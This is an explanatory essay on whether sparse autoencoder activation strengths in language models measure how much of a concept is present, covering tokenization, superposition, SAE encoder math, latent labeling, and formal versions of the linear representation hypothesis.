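# Does the linear representation hypothesis explain graded feature activation in language models?

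## How a sparse autoencoder gives a token an activation strength

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to break its internal state into parts that people can interpret. The language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers. The SAE rebuilds that list using a handful of its thousands or millions of units, called latents. For any one piece of text, nearly all latents are zero, and each of the rest has a positive value called its activation strength. People then label each latent by the kind of text that activates it, such as text about the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Arabic script.

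Activation strengths vary a good deal between texts and between forms of a single word. A latent labeled "dogs" may fire strongly on " dogs", weakly on " Dog" and not at all on " DOG", although all three refer to the same animal. Capitalization doesn't change the concept, so in at least some cases strength may reflect something other than how much of the concept is present. Such cases would be exceptions to the reading that the linear representation hypothesis naturally suggests, in which models store concepts as directions that scale with intensity and a larger activation means more of the concept.

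*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small test posted on the forum LessWrong, found a related pattern for whole passages. It presented the same ideas in several forms, with more or fewer special symbols, and looked for the latents most selective for each form. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, forms of the same topic shared few of these latents. The mean overlap was 0.15 and 0.18, where 1 would mean identical sets. Passages aren't word forms, and the post reports only moderate confidence in the method. Still, the way a text is written clearly affects which latents fire on it.

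### Tokens and word forms

Language models process text as tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or punctuation. Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

Spaces and capitals count as part of the token. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) ran "Hello world!" through the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and got the numbers 9906, 1917 and 0. The number 1917 stands for " world" with its leading space, so "world" without the space has a different number. The programmer Simon Willison found that " David" is 3271 and "David" is 11006. Capitals also change the number. In OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them*, " red" is 2266 and " Red" is 2296. These numbers are only labels. Nothing in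 3271 and 11006 shows that they stand for the same name, so the model has to learn any connection between them in training.

Tokenizers split less common strings into pieces. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "tiktoken" split into "t", "ik" and "token". Outside the Latin alphabet, even one letter may need several tokens. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE study from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an Arabic letter that becomes two tokens. The study's latent for Arabic script typically fires only on the last token of such a letter. A word split into several tokens therefore has several activation strengths, one for each token. Comparing a one-token form of a word with a three-token form means choosing whether to use the last, the largest or an average of the three strengths.

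### Layers and activation vectors

The model's first step is to look up each token in a table that holds one list of numbers per vocabulary entry. A list of 4,096 numbers is a common size in open-weight models, according to Anthropic's *Tokens and embeddings*. The list then passes through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, each layer makes two additions to it. An attention block adds information from this and earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block adds the result of a further computation on the position itself:

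$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{attention}^{l} + \text{feedforward}^{l}$$

The running total $x^l$ is the token's activation vector at layer $l$. The sequence of these totals is called the "residual stream", and most SAEs for large models work on it. In the middle of the model, the vector carries much more than the token's identity. It also reflects the preceding text and, increasingly, what the model is about to predict. The vector for " dog" therefore differs from sentence to sentence. Information flows only from left to right, so a " dog" near the start of a text has little context in its vector. The SAE handles one token position at a time, as Anthropic notes in later work, so its only access to the context is through that position's vector.

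### Superposition

A single number in the activation vector usually stands for more than one thing. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions and gives each feature its own direction rather than a single number in the vector.

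A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Features whose directions are not exactly at right angles interfere with each other. If two directions have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.1 and the first feature is present at intensity 5, a measurement along the second direction picks up 0.5, even if the second feature is absent. As long as only a few features are present at once, these errors stay small enough that the model still works. But a weak signal along a direction may come from other features rather than the one it represents.

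### From vector to strength

An SAE is designed to undo the superposition. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for one unit of the SAE, where the earlier Anthropic papers use "feature". "Latent" is the better word because the unit is an estimate of something the model represents, and the estimate can be wrong.

Each latent $i$ has an encoder direction $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and all latents share an offset $c$, which the SAE subtracts from the activation vector $x$ before anything else. The encoder multiplies the result with the encoder direction, number by number, adds up the products and then adds the bias:

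$$p_i = w_i \cdot (x - c) + b_i$$

This value, $p_i$, is the pre-activation. In the original design, which Bricken and colleagues used, the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation strength is $f_i = \max(0, p_i)$. If the bias is negative, the feature therefore activates only when the match between vector and direction exceeds the bias's magnitude. Some SAEs don't subtract $c$, which is equivalent to using a different bias.

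The decoder then rebuilds the vector. Each latent has a decoder direction $d_i$, and the reconstruction is the offset plus the decoder directions, each in proportion to its strength:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers over billions of activation vectors to make a loss small. With decoder directions of length one, the loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

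The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents this way on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

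A feature's activation strength on a token is the coefficient that makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping the sparsity penalty low. The loss has no term for concepts, so only experiments can show whether that coefficient also measures how strongly a concept such as "dog" is present at the token.

The penalty also lowers the activation strength. Suppose only one latent is active, its direction is exactly right, and the feature is present in the amount $a$. The SAE's loss, $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, a little below the true amount. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to drop the penalty in the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK design keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. Whether TopK keeps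 a weak activation depends on the other latents, so the same pre-activation can be kept on a token where few others respond and set to zero on a token where many do. A variant called BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses throughout, selects the largest pre-activations across all the tokens in a training batch and switches to a fixed threshold after training.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) proposed another fix, JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. JumpReLU sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The penalty in the loss is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, whatever their strength.

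### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model has two-dimensional activation vectors, and a latent labeled "dogs" has encoder direction (0.8, 0.6) and bias −1. The offset $c$ is zero.

| Token | Activation vector | Before the bias | Strength | Length of vector | Angle to the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " dogs" | (3, 2) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.61 | 3° |
| " dog" | (2.5, 1) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.69 | 15° |
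| " Dog" | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.12 | 10° |
| " DOG" | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.71 | 8° |

For " dogs" the sum is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, and adding the bias of −1 gives 2.6. For " DOG" the sum is 0.7, adding the bias gives −0.3, and ReLU changes that to zero.

The strength of 0.1 on " Dog" looks like noise. Lowering the bias to −1.5 would remove it, but would also reduce the strengths on " dogs" and " dog" to 2.1 and 1.1. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 would remove it and leave the other two at 2.6 and 1.6. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for JumpReLU on these grounds. Either way, " Dog" ends up at zero, like " DOG". Whether a feature fires weakly on a form or not at all can therefore depend on which SAE was trained, even if the language model is the same.

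The bias also changes the ratios between strengths. The strength on " dogs" is 26 times the strength on " Dog", but before the bias is applied the ratio is only about 3.3. Doubling the vector of " Dog" to (2, 1) would multiply its strength by twelve, from 0.1 to 1.2. So even if the latent tracks its concept perfectly, the ratio between two strengths is not the ratio between the amounts of the concept. At best the order of the strengths is meaningful, and perhaps the differences between them.

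### Length and angle

The last two columns of the table show a more basic ambiguity. The sum that the encoder computes equals the length of the encoder direction times the length of the activation vector times the cosine of the angle between them:

$$w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$$

The direction (0.8, 0.6) has length one, so its dot product with a token's vector depends only on the vector's length and the angle between them. A vector of length 2 that points along the latent's direction gives 2. A vector of length 4 at an angle of 60 degrees also gives 2, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. After the bias, both tokens have strength 1, so the strength alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

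In the table, " DOG" lies 8 degrees from the latent's direction and " dog" lies 15 degrees from it, so " DOG" is the better match by angle. However, " DOG" gets an activation of zero and " dog" gets 1.6, only because the vector for " DOG" is about a quarter as long.

Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models normalise the activation vector before each block, which brings all vectors to roughly the same length, so the next block works mainly from the vector's direction. Length still matters indirectly, because each block adds its output to the vector as it was before normalisation, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

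SAE designers treat vector length differently. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation vector to length one before it reaches the SAE, so that a difference in strength can't come from a difference in length. This also makes the strength depend on what else is on the token. Suppose "dogs" is the first axis, and two tokens have the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 2), with equal amounts of "dogs" but more other content in the second. After rescaling, their components along the first axis are 1 and 0.71. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied all vectors by one common factor, which fixes the average length but keeps the differences between tokens. Strengths from the two SAEs therefore measure different things, even if both latents are labeled "dogs".

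Some activation vectors are extremely long. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied enormous values that models produce at a few positions, often largely regardless of the text there. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the activation vectors lay along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was mostly due to the first position in the text, and excluding it lowered that direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% even without the first position. A comparison between two forms of a word should at least avoid putting either form first in the text.

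### Where the labels come from

Researchers usually work out what a latent stands for by looking at the text on which it is strongest. Templeton and colleagues introduce their latents with examples from the 20 inputs that activate each one most strongly. Often a language model writes the label from examples of the latent firing, a method called auto-interpretation. Top examples are a sensible place to start, since the largest strengths generally have the largest effect on the model's output. But a label based on them is a guess about what the latent stands for at lower strengths.

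Bricken and colleagues checked their latent for Arabic script across its whole range of activation strengths. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, so the label is a good one. That share rises to 98% where the strength is above 5 and falls to 25% where the latent is barely active. Someone who saw only the top examples might have taken any activation, however weak, as a sign of Arabic.

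A zero activation can also be misleading, because the model may still represent the concept. In the paper's random examples, the same latent failed to fire on five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", the counterpart of English "the", and a different latent specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. The SAE had divided the script between latents, so a person watching only one of them would have seen the concept disappear for a token.

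Labels are also less reliable than they look. Neuronpedia, a public online catalogue of latents, lists two automatic explanations for one latent in GPT-2 Small. One language model produced "instances of capitalized words", and another produced references to "caps". If the first is right, the latent responds to how a word is written and should activate differently on "Dog" and "dog", but if the second is right, it responds to a topic. For another latent, a Neuronpedia user wrote that it fires on the word "of" and a few word fragments, while according to the automatic explanation it responds to capitals in the middle of names.

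Some latents respond to surface features of the text. Sun and colleagues found latents, active on more than a tenth of all tokens, that track position in the sentence or part of speech, or promote tokens with a given initial letter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared stable latents, which recur when researchers retrain the SAE, with unstable ones, which don't. Explanations of the unstable latents more often involved word fragments, capitals and punctuation, which is a reason to be careful with any single latent that seems to separate two spellings.

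Scoring the labels is of limited help. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every instance of "stop" still got a high score, because the scoring method gave far more weight to finding the right cases than to avoiding false alarms. Their own method needs less compute and measures both kinds of error, but as they acknowledge, it treats a latent as either on or off, so a label can score well without predicting anything about the difference between 2.6 and 1.6.

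Templeton and colleagues examined the full range of activations for four latents they had picked for their clear meanings, using a language model to rate about 1,000 activations of each. Strong activations fitted the labels better than weak ones. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest that strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The weaker fit might also arise because the SAE separates features imperfectly, directions interfere, or the label is slightly off. Their data don't show which explanation is correct. Later work at Anthropic includes a case that looks like confidence. In a drawing of a dog written as computer code, the response to an eye was weaker when the researchers moved the line for that eye to the top, probably because the model did not yet have the context to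 identify the circle.

A gap in strength like the one between " dogs" and " dog" could be explained in four main ways. The explanation closest to the linear representation hypothesis is that a higher strength means more of the concept, or more evidence that it is present. Strength may instead depend on the token itself, meaning which string it is and how common it was in the training text. The SAE may also create the gap, either through its penalty and thresholds or through absorption, in which a specialised latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Finally, the concept may not have a single direction with a single intensity, in which case one latent's strength measures only part of how the model represents it.

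## What the linear representation hypothesis says about strength

The idea that models store concepts as directions goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that small networks learned for individual words in the early 2010s. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". For some relations between words, the difference between the two words' vectors is about the same for every pair. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) write this as $h_b - h_a \approx v$ in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, where $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the two words' vectors and $v$ is the shared difference.

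This finding is about differences between words. If "king" and "queen" differ by the same vector as "man" and "woman", then the change from male to female has a direction. We can't infer from this how strongly "king" represents royalty, or whether it does so more strongly than "queen".

### The formula

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic turned the intuition into a formula in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A representation is linear in their sense if every feature $f_i$ has a direction $W_{f_i}$ and the activation vector is the sum

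$$h = x_{f_1} W_{f_1} + x_{f_2} W_{f_2} + \dots$$

where $x_{f_1}$ is the value at which the first feature is active. The decoder of an SAE has the same form, with latents in place of features, so it is natural to take a latent's activation strength as an estimate of $x_f$.

This definition requires the step from feature values to the vector to be linear, but it doesn't restrict how the text determines those values. The formula therefore allows graded values without requiring or explaining them. A feature that only takes the values 0 and 1 satisfies it, and so does a feature that is 2.6 on " dogs" and 1.6 on " dog" for no reason a person would recognise.

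The main argument for expecting linear representations is that a model can use them easily. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a feature has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step. This is a good reason to expect directions but a weaker reason to expect meaningful degrees of activation, since a neuron that responds to dogs may only need to detect whether a dog is present.

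Later statements of the hypothesis are no more specific about what the coefficient measures. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, require only that the features present in an input have non-negative coefficients. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a non-negative scaling to denote a feature's presence, but differences in the scaling's value need not mean anything.

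### Olah's two criteria

Chris Olah, who had worked on the 2022 paper, later thought its definition was confusing because it combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thinks the second is much deeper, because most interpretability work can adapt if some features need several dimensions, but a great many questions reopen if features don't add and scale. He made these points in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), notes that the team asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting.

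He gave mathematical linearity two criteria. The first, composition as addition, is that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that multiplying a feature's vector by a positive number changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning. If $D$ is the direction for "dog", then $3D$ is a stronger "dog", not a wolf or a puppy. The positive multiples of $D$ form a ray, and changing the meaning requires changing direction. A bias may shift the zero point. *one dimensional vs multi dimensional features*, a short explainer on LessWrong, gives the example of colour, where moving outward along the ray for a shade of orange makes that orange more intense, and getting to red means moving to a different ray.

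The second criterion is the part of the hypothesis about activation strength, but it only describes how a model would represent an intensity. The criterion would be satisfied whether the intensity measured how typical a dog the text describes, how likely it is that the text is about a dog at all, or how much the word matters for predicting the next token.

Some features may not satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on how to formulate the hypothesis, and points to features that encode a value, such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which belongs to a different angle and isn't a stronger version of the first one. Doubling 0.8 gives 1.6, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1.

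Olah also suggested a third criterion, that features be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function of the activation vector gives the feature's intensity, up to some noise. He wasn't sure how to formalise it or whether it belongs in the definition. It follows from the other criteria for one-dimensional features with well-separated directions, but it may not for multidimensional features, where neighbouring points are almost parallel.

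SAE encoders rely on this kind of readability. How much it guarantees depends on the definition of linear representation, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives three. Under the standard definition, a feature is linearly represented if a flat boundary separates the vectors of inputs that have it from those of inputs that don't. A feature can meet this definition even if its strength is meaningless, because only the side of the boundary matters. A stricter definition requires a vector that reads off the feature's value with a small error on every input. The third uses a ReLU to remove negative interference and requires only that the error be small on average, so the error could still be large on a rare word form. Evidence that a simple classifier can detect a concept in a model's activations usually supports the standard definition, which doesn't require the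 feature's strength to be meaningful.

### Storing a value and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat storage and reading as separate hypotheses. A feature in their framework is a function $z_i$ that gives every text $\ell$ a number, independently of any model. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of representation vectors $a_i$, weighted by those numbers:

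$$f(\ell) = \sum_i z_i(\ell)\, a_i$$

Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is also a probe vector $b_i$ that recovers the number to within some error $\epsilon$:

$$|\, b_i \cdot f(\ell) - z_i(\ell)\,| < \epsilon$$

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs for $m$ features if at most $k$ are active at once. Classical results show that on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough if the decoder may be nonlinear. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ are enough and that the requirement can't be much lower. Ten times as many active features therefore require roughly ten times the dimensions with a nonlinear decoder and up to a hundred times with linear probes. In layers between these two sizes, a nonlinear decoder can recover the stored values exactly, but no set of linear probes gets them all right on every input.

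In both cases the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions, which leaves room for superposition, but reading strengths precisely is harder. In the construction behind the upper bound, halving the error takes four times as many dimensions. The bound on the error is $k$ times the largest overlap between directions, so with 100 active features, values of at most 1 and overlaps of up to 0.01, the worst-case error is 1, as large as a feature's maximum value. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so a typical error would be smaller, but a small difference between two strengths could still easily be interference. Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU, as an SAE encoder does, doesn't remove the limit. Garg and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for that case, even if the features are only on or off.

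They also show that the vector that writes a feature (its representation vector) can differ from the vector that reads it (its probe), and in an extreme construction the two are almost at right angles. An accurate reading requires the probe for one feature to be nearly at right angles to the representation vectors of the others, but the angles between the representation vectors themselves matter little. The writing and reading directions must nearly coincide only if all these vectors have a length close to one. Garg and colleagues suggest that this clears up a confusion about SAEs, where the encoder and decoder directions of a latent often differ and people have wondered which is the true feature direction. The decoder direction corresponds to the representation vector and the encoder direction to the probe.

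### Four claims in one

Suppose a latent labeled "dogs" has a strength of 2.6 on one token and 1.6 on another. To conclude that the first token has more "dog" in it, one has to accept four claims:

1. The activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient.
2. Changing a coefficient changes the feature's intensity and not its meaning.
3. The latent's activation strength is a good estimate of the coefficient.
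4. The coefficient matches the degree to which a person would say the concept is present.

Graded activation corresponds to graded meaning only if all four claims are true. The first two are part of the linear representation hypothesis. The other two are about the SAE and human judgment, and could be false even if the hypothesis is true of every feature in the model.

Some direct evidence suggests that activation vectors are sums of a few directions. Deng and colleagues decomposed the vectors of several small language models with sparse coding, which has the same aim as an SAE but solves a separate optimisation problem for each vector. They estimated how many features were active and compared the result with random vectors. The token embeddings of every model were much sparser than random, as were the vectors at every layer of four small BERT models. This supports the additive picture, at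 least for models of that size, but doesn't test whether any particular coefficient means anything.

The same paper gives a reason for caution in treating coefficients as estimates. Deng and colleagues also ran their method on artificial data with a known number of active features, and it produced too many non-zero coefficients. Some absent features therefore got positive coefficients. SAEs are a different method with a similar objective, so they may also produce weak activations for features that are absent.

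The coefficient also has no fixed unit, because doubling the length of a direction and halving its coefficients leaves every activation vector unchanged. Yao and colleagues point out that none of the common formulations of the hypothesis requires a fixed scale, whereas any statement about lengths or magnitudes does. SAE training usually sets the scale by convention, giving every decoder direction length one. A strength of 2 on a "dogs" latent therefore needn't be the same amount as a strength of 2 on a "cats" latent. Comparing one latent across two tokens is safer, because the arbitrary scale is the same for both.

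The mathematics gives no reason to prefer a scale that people would recognise. Garg and colleagues let a feature be any function from texts to numbers. One such function could be the average rating that people give when asked how much a text is about dogs. Another could be the output of the "dogs" latent itself, in which case the coefficient would trivially match the strength exactly. To test the claim, researchers have to fix the scale before they look at the latent.

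Much of the literature doesn't test these claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of papers use the hypothesis mainly as a working assumption to justify linear probes, SAEs or steering. Such a paper may report excellent results without adding much evidence about strength.

### What follows for " dog" and " dogs"

Different forms of a word are a useful test because the concept stays the same. Suppose the model has a direction $D$ for "dog" and a direction $P$ for the plural, and represents the plural by adding $P$. Leaving out everything else in the vectors,

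$$h(\text{dog}) = 2D, \qquad h(\text{dogs}) = 2D + P$$

The coefficient of $D$ is 2 in both. If capitalization has a direction $C$, then " Dog" is $2D + C$, and the coefficient is again 2. So the most straightforward application of the hypothesis predicts that a "dogs" latent should be equally strong on all three forms, which is nearly the opposite of what people often take it to predict. If the strengths differ, the hypothesis alone doesn't explain the difference.

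Some of the difference between " dog" and " dogs" has to be in the direction, because a model needs to tell them apart to choose between "is" and "are", and scaling isn't supposed to change the meaning. The plural therefore can't be just a larger coefficient, even if several dogs are more "dog" than one. A larger coefficient also wouldn't explain capitals.

Overlap between directions is one possible cause of differences in activation. Let $D$ be (1, 0) and $P$ be (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. Then " dog" has the vector (2, 0) and " dogs" has (2.6, 0.8). An encoder that reads along $D$ gets 2 for the singular and 2.6 for the plural, a difference of 30%, although the true coefficient is the same. Garg and colleagues call this positive interference. If $P$ pointed partly away from $D$, the encoder would get a lower value for the plural instead. A probe along (1, −0.75), which is at right angles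 to $P$, gives exactly 2 for both words, but whether training finds this probe is an empirical question.

The vectors may also have more than one good decomposition. Yao and colleagues note that different sets of directions and coefficients can produce the same activation vectors, and that a preference for sparsity reduces this ambiguity but generally doesn't remove it. In the example, $2D + P$ is the same vector as $D + (D + P)$. An SAE with one latent for $D$ and another for $D + P$ would reconstruct both words perfectly, and its "dog" latent would have strength 2 on the singular and 1 on the plural. The L1 penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it is lower on " dogs" for the description with unequal "dog" coefficients. With directions of length one, the total strength on that word is 2.79 using $D$ and $D + P$, compared with 3 using $D$ and $P$.

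A third possibility is that the true coefficients differ, because the model has better evidence for a dog in one case or because one form is more common. The formula allows this too, but then the explanation is whatever makes the coefficients differ.

If coefficients reflect degrees of meaning, the coefficient for heat should rise from " warm" to " hot" to " scalding", because these words differ in degree. A gap between " dog" and " Dog" as large as the one between " warm" and " scalding" counts against this graded reading, since " dog" and " Dog" differ only in capitalization.

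### Park and colleagues' geometry

The strictest mathematical versions of the hypothesis come from Park and colleagues. They start from the last step of a language model, in which the probability of a next token $y$ after a context $x$ is

$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the vector for the context and $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector for token $y$. Their first paper defined linear representation in three ways, through differences between paired words, measurement with a linear probe, and intervention by adding a vector. A central result is that the "causal inner product", a way of measuring lengths and angles, unifies the three definitions. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently have directions at right angles.

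For paired words, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates the definition as

$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha\, \bar{\gamma}_W, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

where $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are the two words, say a singular and its plural, and $\bar{\gamma}_W$ is the direction of the concept. The factor $\alpha$ only has to be positive, so the step from " dog" to " dogs" can be longer than the step from " cat" to " cats". The definition fixes the direction of the step and leaves its length open. But it does imply that the whole step lies along the plural direction. If the "dog" direction is at right angles to that, the step doesn't change the amount of "dog", and the prediction of equal coefficients follows.

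Park and colleagues later extended the approach from pairs to categories such as "animal". Whether every word in a category gets the same projection onto its direction depends on a condition that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes from their definition of a binary attribute. Pushing the context vector along one attribute's direction must leave the probabilities of other, separate attributes unchanged. Suppose we push by an amount $\alpha$ along a direction $u$ for "animal". From the formula for the probabilities, the odds of " dogs" against " dog" change by the factor

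$$\exp\big(\alpha\, u \cdot (\gamma(\text{dogs}) - \gamma(\text{dog}))\big)$$

" dog" and " dogs" are both animal words and differ only in number, so a push toward animals shouldn't favour either of them. It must therefore multiply the odds of " dogs" against " dog" by 1 for every $\alpha$, which is possible only if both words have the same projection onto $u$. The same is true of any two animal words that differ only in other attributes. If the projections were 2 for " dogs" and 1.5 for " dog", a push of size 2 would multiply the odds of the plural by $e$, about 2.7, so steering toward animals would also steer toward plurals.

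If the condition holds exactly, all animal words have the same projection, and the attribute is either present or absent. On this version of the hypothesis, graded strength across word forms is a departure from linear representation.

I doubt that real models satisfy the condition exactly, and it may not carry over to SAEs in any case.

 

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the work on categories covers only output vectors and single-token concepts. SAEs usually read vectors from the middle of the model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the geometry of categories from how often words appear near each other, and concludes that it is robust but need not come from exactly orthogonal directions. If the directions are not exactly orthogonal, the projections need not be exactly equal.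 Yao and colleagues report an objection from Golechha and colleagues that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly orthogonal anyway, and that whitening, a rescaling that evens out the variance across directions, can produce the same effect. Near-orthogonality is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned separate concepts.

### Weak and strong versions

All of this assumes that the model has a "dog" direction. Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questioned how widely that kind of assumption holds in his 2024 post *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Under the weak version of the hypothesis, models represent some or many of their features as directions, while under the strong version they represent all or nearly all of them that way. Smith thinks considerable evidence supports the weak version but the strong one is much more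 speculative, since finding many linear features doesn't show that the rest are linear. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) instead proposes a strengthened hypothesis.

If only the weak version is true, a latent with a convincing label may not correspond to a direction that the model uses, so anyone interpreting its strength has to show that this particular latent does.

Smith separates both versions of the hypothesis from monosemanticity, the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. His counterexample is a loop counter, which a model could store as a direction. The direction's coefficient would be graded, precise and useful to the model, but it wouldn't measure the degree of anything in the text. Smith also doubts that "dog" is a simple concept. It might be a compound of breeds, and a model might represent "greyhound" with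 its own feature or as a variation on "dog". If there's no right choice between these, the correct amount of "dog" on a token is unclear.

While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, Smith found SAE latents that seemed to act as noun-number features in that computation. But judged by the examples that activated them most across the whole dataset, many of these latents looked more specialised. He concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere.

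Commenters on the post mostly accepted the distinction and asked how to test it. One thought there might be no empirical difference between a false strong hypothesis and a true one whose features people can't interpret. This commenter and collaborators had found that many concepts didn't steer well, which the commenter took as weak evidence against the strong version. Smith agreed that a test would be difficult. He said stronger versions seem to predict a set of true features on which a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should converge, but he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Without such convergence, two SAEs can assign different strengths to the same token without either being wrong.

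Another reply argued that features are directions. If a model has to make a decision based on a feature, a boundary separates the two outcomes, and the feature's direction is at right angles to that boundary. Smith answered that the best reason to believe in linear features is that people keep finding them. The argument from decisions also gives little support to graded meaning, because a decision depends on which side of the boundary a vector falls, not how far away it is. Looking back on the post later, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that a better title would have said outright that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong.

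## The view that strength measures a concept's degree or the evidence for it

When a model has a direction for a concept, people who consider a latent's strength meaningful may take it to measure either degree, meaning how much of the concept is present, or evidence, meaning how likely the concept is to be present at all. A heat latent that fires more strongly on " scalding" than on " warm" fits the degree view. A dog latent that fires more strongly after "it barked at the postman" than after "it ran across the garden" fits the evidence view, since barking makes it more likely that the animal is a dog but doesn't make it more of a dog.

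### Why a model might store either

A concept's degree and the evidence for it both help a model predict text. The words that follow "the soup was scalding" differ from those that follow "the soup was warm", so a good predictor needs to represent how hot the soup is. Under the linear representation hypothesis, scaling a feature's vector changes only the feature's intensity, so a model could store that information efficiently as distance along a "heat" direction.

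The argument that strength measures evidence starts from the formula for next-token probabilities, which exponentiates each token's score, so adding to a score multiplies that token's odds. Suppose each unit of strength on a dog latent adds 0.5 to the score of " leash" relative to some neutral word. A strength of 2 then multiplies the odds of " leash" by $e^{1}$, about 2.7, and a strength of 6 multiplies them by $e^{3}$, about 20. Evidence combines the same way under Bayes' rule, where each independent clue multiplies the odds and so adds to the log-odds. If "barked", "kennel" and "collar" each add a little along one direction, the total can serve as the log-odds that a dog is involved.

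In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, latents act on the output scores in this linear way, apart from a rescaling step. The researchers acknowledge that the claim rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments for deeper models, except when activations are very small. So a graded strength would be useful to a model, but that doesn't show that latents have one.

Unlike the degree reading, the evidence reading could also explain why a latent would be weaker on " Dog" than on " dog". The capitalised form is more often part of a name or a title, so it is weaker evidence that the text is about a dog.

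### An observation that would separate them

To tell degree from evidence, a researcher would have to vary the amount of something while keeping its probability fixed, then vary the probability while keeping the amount fixed. In an example with invented numbers, "warm" counts as one unit of heat, "scalding" counts as three, and "may be" means a probability of one third.

| Text | Amount | Probability | Strength if degree | Strength if evidence | Strength if expected amount |
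|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup is warm" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The soup is scalding" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| "The soup may be scalding" | 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |

If strength measures degree, it should rise from the first sentence to the second and stay the same from the second to the third. If it measures evidence, it should stay the same and then fall. A model might instead store the product of the two, the expected amount, in which case "is warm" and "may be scalding" would have the same strength. Nobody could tell from that number alone whether the model represented mild heat as certain or intense heat as possible.

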